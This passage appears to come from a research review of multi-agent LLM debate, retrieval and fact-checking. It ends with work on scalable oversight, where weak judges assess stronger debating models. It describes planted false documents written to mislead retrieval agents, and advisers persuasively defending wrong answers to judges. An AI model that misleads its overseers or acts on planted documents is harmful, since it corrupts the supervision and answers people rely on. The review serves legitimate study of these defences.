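On FEVEROUS, one type of tool raised accuracy from 40.0% to 60.5%, and a second type raised it to 71.5%. Averaged over the four tests, the mixed pair beat the better single-tool pair by 7.8 points, a gap that chance would not easily produce on 800 claims.

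The table doesn't show that the tools have to belong to different agents. Two agents that send similar queries to the same tool probably get many of the same documents, so the mixed pair may have had more to read. MADKE, whose debaters share one pool drawn from Wikipedia and Google, averaged 68.0% in Jeong and colleagues' tests, compared with about 63% for either single-tool pair. Most of the benefit may therefore come from having both sources, whichever agent has them. Letting both agents use both tools would settle this.

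Rewriting the queries helped much less. Compared with a control that searched with the original claim in every round, rewriting added 2.0 points on FEVER, 2.5 on FEVEROUS, 1.0 on AVeriTeC and nothing on FAVIQ. The total gain was 11 correct answers out of 800, which could easily be due to chance.

Rewriting a query can find evidence that the first search missed. In one case, the system was checking a claim about how many runs the baseball player Mel Ott batted in. Its first query found only figures for single seasons, and it answered that it lacked enough information. A later query asked for his career total and found that it was 1,860. Cases like this may be rare because many claims need only one search. Queries also can't be rewritten when a debate ends in the first round, and the paper doesn't report how many debates did.

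Using the scores to decide when a debate may end raised accuracy on all four tests, by as much as 4.5 points on FAVIQ. But the version without scores always ran every round, so some of the gain may come from stopping sooner. In a separate test on FEVER, accuracy rose until round three and fell slightly in round four.

### How much of the gain belongs to debate

The paper's main comparison sets Tool-MAD against other designs. These are averages over the same four tests:

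| System | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47.0 | 58.4 |
| One agent, step by step | 49.5 | 55.6 |
| One agent with Wikipedia retrieval | 44.0 | 56.4 |
| Debate without retrieval | 52.9 | 45.9 |
| MADKE | 68.0 | 56.5 |
| Tool-MAD | 71.0 | 74.0 |

With GPT-4o-mini, debate with documents clearly beats debate without them. The 3.0-point difference between MADKE and Tool-MAD is much less certain. Jeong and colleagues used 200 claims per test, so the 95% interval around each of Tool-MAD's scores extends about six points either way. Even over all 800 claims, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two systems is about 4.5 points if their errors are unrelated, though it may be somewhat smaller if both systems answered the same claims.

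The 17.5-point lead over MADKE with Llama is too large for chance, but MADKE's own score is oddly low. It is below the score of Llama alone, mostly because of AVeriTeC, where Llama scored 51.0% alone and 31.0% with MADKE. The documents may have misled the debaters, or MADKE may have transferred badly to a new model. Either could explain part of the lead, so it is hard to credit all of it to different tools and repeated searches.

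The single agent is the weakest part of the comparison. It could search Wikipedia but not the web, so Tool-MAD had more sources as well as more agents. On FEVEROUS, it scored 24.0%, while the bare model scored 37.0% without retrieval. Yet in the tool experiment, giving the same Wikipedia search to just one of two debaters raised accuracy from 40.0% to 57.5%. Debate may make the documents useful, or the single agent may have been badly set up, since Jeong and colleagues report that it often retrieved irrelevant or incomplete documents.

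A better control would give one agent the documents from both tools, then take a vote over several of its answers. Jeong and colleagues did neither. They also compared Tool-MAD with GPT-4o (58.9%) and DeepSeek-R1 (66.1%), but those larger models answered from memory, and a small model with a search engine can beat a large one without it even when there is no debate.

Live search raises another problem, because the web changes after a dataset is labelled. For one claim about the police chief of Fort Myers, the web agent found that the chief had recently died and labelled the claim refuted, while the older official label was "supported". A search may also give away the answer by finding a published fact-check of the same claim, and the paper describes no filter for these.

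Retrieval also doesn't help every debate. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, debate without retrieval scored 22.5%, MADKE 21.5% and Tool-MAD 29.0%. The gap between MADKE and debate without retrieval is only two questions out of 200, which means little. All three systems did worse than random guessing, since each question has three possible answers (yes, no or maybe). On MedQA, MADKE beat debate without retrieval by 16 points, and Tool-MAD beat it by 19.

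### Debating the search itself

In Tool-MAD, each agent writes its own queries and no other agent disputes them. *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Debate-Augmented RAG, a two-stage system that adds a debate about what to search for.

The first stage starts with the question as the only query. One agent argues that the queries and results are good enough, and a challenger proposes dropping, changing or adding queries. A judge picks one of the two positions, and the process repeats until the queries stop changing or three rounds have passed.

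In the second stage, one agent answers from the retrieved documents and the challenger answers from memory alone. They read each other's answers and revise their own for up to three rounds. A second judge then chooses between their final answers.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues tested each stage separately with Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions per dataset. The scores are the percentages that exactly matched the reference answer:

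| Test | Ordinary retrieval | Query debate only | Answer debate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.2 | 38.2 | 34.4 | 36.8 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8 | 57.2 | 60.4 | 60.8 |
| PopQA | 37.6 | 39.6 | 37.6 | 38.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 14.8 | 16.0 | 26.0 | 28.8 |
| HotpotQA | 25.8 | 28.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| StrategyQA | 62.6 | 64.6 | 68.8 | 69.2 |

The first three tests mostly need one fact per question, and the others need several. Debating the queries changed accuracy by between −3.6 and +2.4 points. There was little to debate, because questions ended up with only 1.06 to 1.17 queries on average. The judge almost always left the search nearly unchanged, and nobody checked whether that was the right decision.

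The answer debate produced most of the improvement, and only on questions that need several facts. Part of this gain came from the challenger's memory. For 338 of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions, the documents didn't contain the answer. The answer debate raised the number of these answered correctly from 24 to 65, which accounts for 41 of the 64 questions it gained on that test.

On simpler questions, letting the model use its memory again through debate sometimes led it to overrule documents that were right. The reported figures for TriviaQA imply that the answer debate got 29 more questions right where the documents lacked the answer and 11 fewer where they contained it. On Natural Questions, the corresponding changes were a gain of two and a loss of nine.

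Disagreement can also lead an agent to recheck its documents. One question was whom the character Fez marries in *That '70s Show*. The agent with documents first answered "Nina", a girlfriend mentioned in one passage, and the challenger named another girlfriend from memory. In the next round, the first agent found Fez's marriage to Laurie Forman in a different passage that had been in its prompt from the start, and the challenger accepted this answer.

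When both agents could read the documents, accuracy fell on every test, with the largest drop on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 28.8% to 22.0%. More discussion didn't reliably help either. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 62.4% after one round of answer debate and 60.8% after three.

The full Debate-Augmented RAG system made about ten model calls per question on StrategyQA, while ordinary retrieval needs one. Hu, Zhang and colleagues didn't compare it with a vote over ten answers based on the same documents. A vote that combined answers from documents with answers from memory would be an even better control, because it would give the model's memory the same chance to help without any debate. Two of the rival systems scored 0.0% and 0.4% on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, almost certainly because the scoring program couldn't read their answers, so Debate-Augmented RAG's lead over them isn't evidence that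 it answers better.

### What the judges contribute

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a judge. MADKE's judge only checks whether the agents agree, so it functions as a moderator, and the summariser produces the answer. MADKE used 27.5% fewer output tokens than the fixed-length debate of Du and colleagues, which the paper attributes to the judge's early stopping. However, the two methods also differ in their documents and prompts, and the figure excludes the tokens that the agents read.

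Debate-Augmented RAG has one judge for each stage, and removing a stage removes both its judge and its debaters. To measure how much the answer debate's judge contributes, researchers could keep that debate but always accept the final response of the agent with documents. If accuracy stayed the same, the judge would not be improving it.

Tool-MAD's judge would be easy to test, because it acts only when the agents fail to produce an accepted answer. Researchers could replace the judge with a rule that picks the answer with the higher faithfulness score, then compare the two on the claims that reach it. Jeong and colleagues don't report how many claims reached the judge or how often it was right. If there were only a few, even a perfect judge could have changed the overall results very little.

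### Discounting repeated evidence

An agent that keeps citing the same document can sound increasingly convincing without having learned anything. Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026), in *Fact or Fake?*, tried to correct for this in a system that checks claims made by an image and its caption. A model first gathers evidence with web searches, image analysis and other tools. A sceptic and a supporter then debate it, citing items and stating their confidence c in each round. The system adjusts that confidence:

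effective confidence = κ × c,

where κ is 1 if the agent cites at least one item that it has not cited before. If every citation is a repeat, κ is a fixed penalty between 0 and 1. With a penalty of 0.5, an agent that claims 90% confidence on old evidence counts as 45% confident.

The rule is crude because an agent can avoid the penalty by adding one trivial citation, or by citing something that its opponent has already used, since each agent has a separate record. It also penalises an agent for continuing to cite a decisive document. In the Ostrey debate, C would lose confidence for citing the council minutes twice, even though they settle the question. The adjusted confidence affects the verdict only through the transcript that the judge reads. Sagar and colleagues don't give the value of the penalty or test the system without it, so there is no evidence that the penalty helps.

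One experiment added the output of a deepfake detector, a program that looks for signs of manipulation in an image's pixels, to the shared evidence. The system's F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.81 to 0.74 on one benchmark and from 0.55 to 0.51 on another. A detector can correctly report that a photograph is authentic when its caption is false, which makes the false claim look better supported.

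Debate didn't reliably catch the detector's mistakes. In one case, the detector missed a realistic face swap. The system then cut short its own analysis of the image, both debaters cited the detector's result, and the judge accepted the claim as real. Assigning one debater to doubt the claim didn't help, because it relied on the same faulty evidence as its opponent.

### Weighing arguments in a graph

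*Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2026) replaces the judge with a formula. Its agents forecast whether events will happen, without reading one another's work. Each agent builds a graph with the forecast claim at the top and arguments for and against it below, sometimes with a second layer of arguments about those arguments. Every argument has a base score between 0 and 1. Some agents write their arguments from memory, and others first read abstracts of news articles.

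A program merges the graphs. If two arguments are similar enough in meaning and bear on the same point in the same direction, they become one argument, usually with the average of their scores. The program then combines the supporting arguments into a single strength,

s = 1 − the product of (1 − strength) over all supporting arguments,

and computes a in the same way for the attacking arguments. If v is the claim's base score, its final strength is

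v + (1 − v)(s − a) when s is at least a, and v − v(a − s) when a is larger.

Merging repeated arguments can reverse a verdict. Suppose that A and B each support the Ostrey claim with the budget argument, scored 0.6, and C attacks it with the asbestos work, scored 0.8. The claim starts at 0.5 and counts as true if its final strength is above that. If the budget argument counts twice, the combined support s is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, and the claim ends at 0.52, which counts as true. After merging, s is 0.6, and the claim ends at 0.40, which counts as false. Merging helps here because A and B are repeating the same guess, but like any filter for repeated arguments, it can also discard independent confirmation.

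Retrieval had mixed effects on the individual agents. With one layer of arguments and a neutral starting score, six models averaged 72% accuracy on 388 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus when given no articles, 79% with New York Times abstracts and 78% with Guardian abstracts. The weaker models gained most. Mistral's accuracy rose from 61% to 79%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 81% to 78% or 79%, depending on the newspaper. On 2,923 questions from another site, Good Judgment Open, average accuracy fell from 73% to 71% with either newspaper.

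The Metaculus gain should be interpreted with some caution, because the system could use any article published before a question closed, including late news that had nearly settled the outcome. Gorur and colleagues also don't report how often the forecast events happened. If most did not happen, always answering "no" would also score well, and some of the gain might come from articles making the models less willing to predict change.

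The agents did much worse when the system used the articles directly as arguments. On Good Judgment Open, that method scored 43% with the Times and 49% with the Guardian, possibly because news abstracts seldom contain arguments. A model had to infer what an article implied for the question before the system could use the article in the graph.

Combining two agents often improved on the weaker one and sometimes on both, but it could also do worse than either alone. With two layers of arguments and no articles, the merged graph of Llama-3 and Mixtral scored 43% on Good Judgment Open, while Llama-3 alone scored 63% and Mixtral 56%. Three agents combined did not always beat the best of the three alone. Using two newspapers brought less variety than might be expected from Tool-MAD's two tools, since the arguments drawn from the Times and the Guardian overlapped heavily.

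The graph shows which argument moved a forecast, but Gorur and colleagues don't compare its accuracy with a plain average of the agents' forecasts. Averaging is a strong baseline in this field. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which the median forecast of twelve models was about as accurate as a human crowd's. Retrieval can also improve forecasts considerably without a debate. Li and colleagues' review of earlier single-agent systems reports that it substantially narrowed the gap between models and human forecasters.

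## Experiments in which agents hold different or conflicting evidence

Agents that hold different documents can tell each other new facts, but they can also pass on false claims. Some researchers study this by splitting search results among the agents, and others by giving each agent only some of the facts needed for a decision.

### One agent for each document

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built a system called MADAM-RAG for questions on which search results disagree. Their example is the birth year of Michael Jordan. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third gives a false date for the basketball player. A good answer includes both real dates and leaves out the false one. A majority vote can't do that, because it returns a single answer. The system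 works like this:

1. Each document goes to one agent, which answers the question from that document alone. All the agents are copies of one model.
2. An aggregator reads the agents' answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation. It may list several answers, and it may drop any that it considers false.
3. Each agent reads the aggregator's answer and explanation, then keeps or revises its own.
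4. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

The aggregator is both judge and moderator. It never reads the documents, and the agents learn about each other's evidence only from its summary.

Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs to test the system. It is a set of 500 questions about names that several people or things may share. Each question has one to three right answers, each supported by one to three documents. Each question also comes with up to two documents that give a false answer and up to two that are irrelevant or low-quality. On average, a question has 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a right answer. A response counts as correct only if it contains every right answer and no false one.

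The comparison also used FaithEval, in which documents conflict but only one answer is right. One rival system put all the documents into a single prompt. Another, Astute RAG, groups the documents and the model's own memory into clusters that agree, then answers from the most reliable cluster. These are the percentages correct with Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini:

| Method | FaithEval, Llama | FaithEval, Qwen | FaithEval, GPT | RAMDocs, Llama | RAMDocs, Qwen | RAMDocs, GPT |
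|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 26.7 | 26.4 | 31.0 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| One prompt | 27.3 | 38.5 | 21.0 | 32.6 | 20.6 | 25.0 |
| Astute RAG | 37.1 | 44.6 | 34.0 | 31.8 | 20.8 | 13.0 |
| MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 57.7 | 38.5 | 34.4 | 26.4 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG beat the single prompt by 16 to 19 points on FaithEval. On RAMDocs, which mixes all the problems MADAM-RAG was designed for, it led by only 2 to 6 points, and its nine-question lead with Llama could easily be due to chance. It made about 20 model calls on a typical RAMDocs question that ran for three rounds, while the single prompt used one. Wang and colleagues did not compare it with a vote over repeated answers to the single prompt.

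### What the aggregator and the rounds contribute

Removing the aggregator lowered Llama's accuracy on FaithEval by 19 points. This drop overstates the aggregator's value as a judge, because the substitute just listed all the agents' answers. Under the strict scoring rule, such a list fails if any agent repeats an answer from a false document. A majority vote would have been a fairer substitute on FaithEval, where only one answer is right.

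The test that varied the number of rounds is more informative. With one round, the agents don't receive each other's findings, so the aggregator judges independent answers. That version scored 37.8%, which is 10.5 points above the single prompt. Further rounds added 5.3 points, so about two thirds of the gain came without any discussion. On RAMDocs, going from one round to three raised the share of returned answers that were correct only slightly, from 67.4% to 68.6%, and the system found slightly fewer of the correct answers.

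Two more tests changed the mix of documents. In the first, each question had two right answers and no false documents. One answer always had one supporting document, and the other had one, two or three. As the imbalance grew, the single prompt's accuracy fell by up to 8%, probably because the model increasingly left out the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG's accuracy fell less.

The other test gave each right answer one supporting document and added up to three for a false answer. Scores for the single prompt and Astute RAG both fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG also got worse, but it stayed ahead regardless of how many false documents were added. This case is hard for any design, because when two documents give different birth years for the same person, you can't tell from them which is wrong. The aggregator has to rely on what the model remembers or on how plausible each agent sounds.

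### One false document among ten

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) ran an independent test on 921 factual questions with GPT-5-mini in every role. MADAM-RAG gave each of ten agents one short Wikipedia passage, and in the main test one of the passages was a false document written to mislead. Korn describes the other nine agents as holding correct documents, but the screening ensured only that at least one retrieved passage contained the answer, so some of those agents probably had passages that did not help answer the question.

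The other systems were ordinary retrieval with ten passages in one prompt, a single agent that could search repeatedly, and a recursive system that wrote code to examine about 2,600 passages. Korn's counts imply these percentages:

| System | Right, no false document | Right, with false document | Wrong | Gave both answers | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 92.0 | 16.5 | 72.5 | 10.9 | 0.1 |
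| Searching agent | 92.4 | 51.5 | 29.3 | 18.2 | 1.0 |
| MADAM-RAG | 56.6 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 52.2 | 19.4 |
| Recursive system | 91.5 | 69.1 | 29.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The last four columns describe the test with the false document. MADAM-RAG gave an outright wrong answer to only 14 questions, compared with 668 for ordinary retrieval. But it was much less useful, because even without a false document it gave no definite answer to 41% of questions.

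MADAM-RAG looks less cautious than this on Korn's main measure. Among questions that each system otherwise got right, the false document counts as successful in 81.9% of cases for ordinary retrieval, 45.5% for MADAM-RAG, 43.8% for the searching agent and 24.4% for the recursive system. The totals add up only if these successes include most responses that present both answers. MADAM-RAG should present both answers when a question is ambiguous, but most of these questions had one right answer.

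Separate reading may still have protected the agents from persuasion. When a plainly worded false document reached the systems, it succeeded 52.1% of the time against ordinary retrieval and 53.2% against MADAM-RAG. The more persuasive document succeeded 83.0% of the time against ordinary retrieval but 51.9% against MADAM-RAG. Even so, the searching agent was the better practical choice, because it resisted both kinds of document at least as well and kept its accuracy above 92% when no false document was present.

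The test isn't an exact replication, because agents read each other's full responses between rounds, as in the published code, instead of the summaries that Wang and colleagues describe. The recursive system's advantage may also come from its 2,600 passages, where a single false one has little effect.

### When a vote must fail

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile, a group task in which pooling facts reveals the best option. Some facts are given to every member, and these favour a worse option. The remaining facts are split among the members, and together they outweigh the shared ones and favour the best option. Human groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, so they often choose the worse option.

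A small example shows why voting doesn't help. It simplifies a hiring task from *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Three agents choose between two candidates, Reed and Shaw. Every strength counts equally, and no two private notes list the same strength.

| | Reed's strengths | Shaw's strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Shared briefing | 3 | 1 |
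| Private notes of each agent | 1 | 2 |
| What each agent sees | 4 | 3 |
| Everything pooled | 6 | 7 |

Every agent sees more strengths for Reed, so all three vote for him even though Shaw is the stronger candidate. A judge that reads only the votes will also choose Reed. If each agent discloses one of Shaw's strengths, everyone sees five for Shaw and four for Reed, and the vote changes to Shaw. But if each agent discloses a strength that supports its current choice, everyone sees six for Reed and three for Shaw, so sharing evidence helps only if agents mention facts that count against their own answer.

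### How language models do on hidden profiles

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one task, agents choose an evacuation route. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge and another knows that a dam is about to release water, but neither fact alone rules out the bridge.

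Across 15 models, groups scored 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts scored 80.7%. The best group, which used Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 67.1%. Human groups had the same problem on three of the tasks, scoring 38.5% after discussion and 60.4% when everyone had all the facts from the start. On those tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% after discussion and 73.3% with all the facts.

The benchmark's design makes the gap larger than it would be in ordinary work. Li, Naito and Shirado generated 200 tasks and kept the 57 on which GPT-4.1 did well with all the facts and badly with only its own share of them. The results show that groups can fail this way, but not how often they do elsewhere.

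Prompting closed part of the gap on the three tasks. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that they held different information raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Accuracy fell to 13.3% when the agents had 20 rounds of discussion instead of 15. Prompting one agent to dissent doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy to 49.2% but cut that of Gemini-2.5-Flash from 88.9% to 30.6%.

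Stricter procedures worked much better on a sample of 18 tasks:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of stating facts and objections, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent states all its facts in the first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the third procedure, each agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option may be wrong. The last row shows that these models could combine the facts once they had them, so they failed mainly because they didn't bring the facts into the discussion. The gains may be smaller on other tasks, because GPT-4.1's 3.7% is unusually low. Its groups of four averaged 32.1% on the 58 four-agent tasks.

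### Whether a coordinator closes the gap

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, tested a coordinator that steers the discussion but doesn't answer the question. After each message, every agent reports how likely it considers each option. The coordinator measures disagreement, repetition and new evidence, then either asks an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or state an unshared fact, or invites a quiet agent to contribute. Requests about disagreement go to the agent furthest from the group's average belief, and the others go to the agent that has spoken least. The agents vote at the end.

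Across 12 models, a version with fixed rules averaged 83% on HiddenBench. Agents that simply took turns scored 26%, and agents that had all the facts but didn't discuss them scored about 70%. Removing the request addressed to quiet agents caused the largest drop in accuracy.

A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison gives the coordinator an unfair advantage. Before each message, it tries out every possible request and compares the results, which takes several times as many model calls as taking turns. Its requests also reveal that unshared facts exist. Judging by the scores, the turn-taking results seem to cover all 65 tasks and the coordinator's only 45. On a separate travel-planning benchmark, the coordinator's lead was smaller, at 65.4% to 49.8%. Agents with all the facts scored only 36.6% there, so having everything in one prompt isn't always an advantage.

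A manager without such a procedure may add little. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, split medical facts among GPT-4o agents and added misleading information to both the shared facts and one agent's private facts. On questions that required private facts, voting scored 8.0%, ordinary discussion 62.7% and a manager 56.2%. Across seven models and three sets of tasks, discussion identified the misleading agent only 14.3% of the time.

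### Why facts stay private

Mansuri and colleagues link the failure to agents that keep their disagreement to themselves. In their model, *c* is the chance that an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, and *a* is the chance that it then adopts that answer. A third rate, γ, is how strongly open disagreement moves agents towards the truth on balance. When nearly everyone is wrong, the correct minority is multiplied each round by

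1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

It grows only if c is below γ / (γ + a). For example, with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the group can recover only if agents hide their disagreement less than 55% of the time.

In tests with nine models, discussion did help less as withholding rose above this threshold. To check the cause, Mansuri and colleagues replaced agents' public answers with the majority's, which nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion. Publishing the agents' private answers instead helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models in that test already gave the same answers publicly and privately.

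The model tracks agents' answers but not their evidence, which is a serious omission. It underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong majority, which happened when private clues reached the other agents. Language models that reason before answering tended to disclose clues that supported their own choice, as in the failed version of the Reed and Shaw example. Turning reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting, increased the benefit of discussion in all six models tested.

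*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that, in a logic puzzle about choosing cards, groups of language models often never mentioned a card that only one member had picked, while human groups almost always raised it early.

Agents can also fail to pool their evidence when they exchange only probability estimates. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. Each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match whatever it has seen, so exchanging estimates reveals nothing, while exchanging the connector types shows whether they match. On 60 cases that also involved capacity and temperature, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers and forwarding the facts gave all 60.

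### When to split the evidence

Giving each document to a separate agent protects a source that few others support. If three passages describe the basketball player and one describes the professor, the professor's birth year still reaches the aggregator. But so does the answer from a lone false document. In either case, the aggregator receives one unusual answer and can't read the document to find out why it differs.

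Splitting evidence among agents does the most harm when no single document is enough to answer the question. An agent that knows the river's water level may not mention it, because the level matters only to someone who knows about the dam. Wan and colleagues used only true facts and found that dividing them among GPT-4o agents lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 79.7% on medical questions that required private facts. When Mansuri and colleagues gave each supporting paragraph of a multi-step question to a different agent, discussion produced only small gains.

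Reading a document alone can also make it harder to extract the right answer. *X-MADAM-RAG* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) adapted the one-document-per-agent approach to conflicting Chinese and English sources, with fixed rules in place of debate. When the documents followed simple templates, this system scored 96.7% and the better of two single prompts scored 89.0%. On 100 questions with more natural wording, the system scored 30% and the single prompts scored 65% and 68%. The same rules scored 100% when they were given the correct answer from each document, so the separate readings caused the failure. This was a small test of one 7-billion-parameter model, and larger models may extract answers more reliably. As in Korn's test, the split system was less accurate but also gave fewer unsupported answers (5%, against 19% and 30% for the single prompts).

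The HiddenBench results suggest that when agents are free to share their evidence, full disclosure is better than relying on discussion to bring up the right facts. Splitting the documents among agents makes more sense when each document can answer the question by itself and a minority answer may be valid, or when privacy rules or length prevent pooling. As a compromise, agents could read the documents separately and the aggregator could then consult the originals. None of these experiments compares that design with a single reader given the same documents and computing budget.

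## Experiments in which the judge knows less than the debaters

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems accurately even when they are more capable than their supervisors, who may have to judge work they could not have produced. Developers already use models to grade other models' answers during training, and a grader that misses mistakes rewards them. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of scalable oversight. To test it, researchers use questions with known answers and put the judge at a disadvantage, either by hiding a text that the debaters can read or by using a weaker model as the judge.

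The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which the judge hears one adviser and no opponent. If debate were compared only with a judge working alone, any improvement might come from the help of a stronger model rather than from the debate itself. Consultancy also gives the judge that help, so comparing it with debate shows what an opponent adds. In the original form, the consultant defends the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half, and the judge isn't told which. In the Ostrey library example, the consultant might argue confidently that the town was saving money, and no opponent would be there to mention the asbestos.

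### Hidden stories and verified quotations

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges two-choice questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo defended opposite answers for three rounds. For each turn, the program generated 16 versions of the argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Debaters could write 150 words per turn and consultants 300, so the judge read about the same amount in either format.

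The debaters could also quote the story. A program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, and the judge's instructions were to trust only verified quotations. These are the percentages of questions that judges answered correctly:

| Format | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No story and no adviser | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

A model judge that read the story itself scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading.

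Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. But they became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive.

Much of the benefit came from the quotations. Accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues removed them and left only the arguments, but rose well above that of the full debate when they kept only the quotations. On balance, the arguments therefore misled the judges, and the debaters helped most by finding the right passages. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

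An exact match proves that the quoted words are in the source. This is enough for questions about a story, because the story determines what is true. It is a weaker safeguard for other questions, because a genuine source can still mislead, as the newspaper column does in the Ostrey example.

Model judges did best after one or two rounds of debate, and human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters.

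### When the judge can see everything

A judge who knows less than the debaters because a text is hidden could catch up by reading it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps when the judge is less capable than the debaters. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks. They hid a text from the judge in three tasks and nothing in the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

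Debate beat consultancy on every task, but whether it beat a judge working alone depended on whether text was hidden from the judge. On the hidden-text tasks, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, though all of them did even better when they could read the text. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than without it.

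Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. When Gemini 1.5 Pro could choose which answer to argue for, it chose the right one on 84% of the text-only questions in which nothing was hidden from the judge. A judge that believed every consultant would therefore score 84% on these questions if consultants chose their own answers, and 50% if the answers were assigned by coin toss.

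They also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it prefers, and open debate, in which one debater does so and the other has to oppose it. Debate had no overall lead in these formats. Open consultancy gave more accurate verdicts on the hidden-text tasks. On the rest, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats and weaker judges did worse with debate. When a second debater argued against the stronger model's chosen answer, judges were much better at noticing that it was wrong, but somewhat worse at accepting it when it was right. Open debate is therefore more attractive when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

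### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let both debaters choose their positions:

1. A proposer solves the problem.
2. A critic, running on the same model, reads the solution, decides whether it agrees and explains why.
3. Both speak in two further rounds. They write at the same time, so neither sees the other's current speech.
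4. A weaker model from the same family reads everything, including the problem, and labels the solution correct or incorrect.

The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles that require finding the rule behind a set of coloured grids. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post that the same three researchers rewrote in June 2026, adds over 700 mathematics questions.

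The table reports balanced accuracy and macro-F1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right solutions that the judge accepts and the share of wrong solutions that it rejects, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. The last four columns give macro-F1, multiplied by 100, for each amount of material that the judge read.

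| Task and models (debaters / judge) | Balanced accuracy, debate minus consultancy (95% interval) | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +14.3 (10.8 to 17.5) | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +1.1 (−1.1 to 3.1) | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.7 (−3.9 to 2.4) | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
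| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | +14.0 (6.3 to 22.1) | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | +13.1 (4.8 to 21.2) | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +6.3 (3.2 to 9.5) | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +5.8 (2.6 to 9.2) | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +2.3 (−0.8 to 5.2) | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

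Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. In the first row, ordinary accuracy rose by only 7.6 points, because 73.7% of the solutions were right and the judge already accepted most of those. The two gains together imply that the share of wrong solutions the judge rejected rose by about 28 percentage points, while the share of right ones it accepted stayed about the same.

The size of that gain depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler one, the judge did better in consultancy, and debate's lead in macro-F1 on code fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues treat the smaller figure as more reliable.

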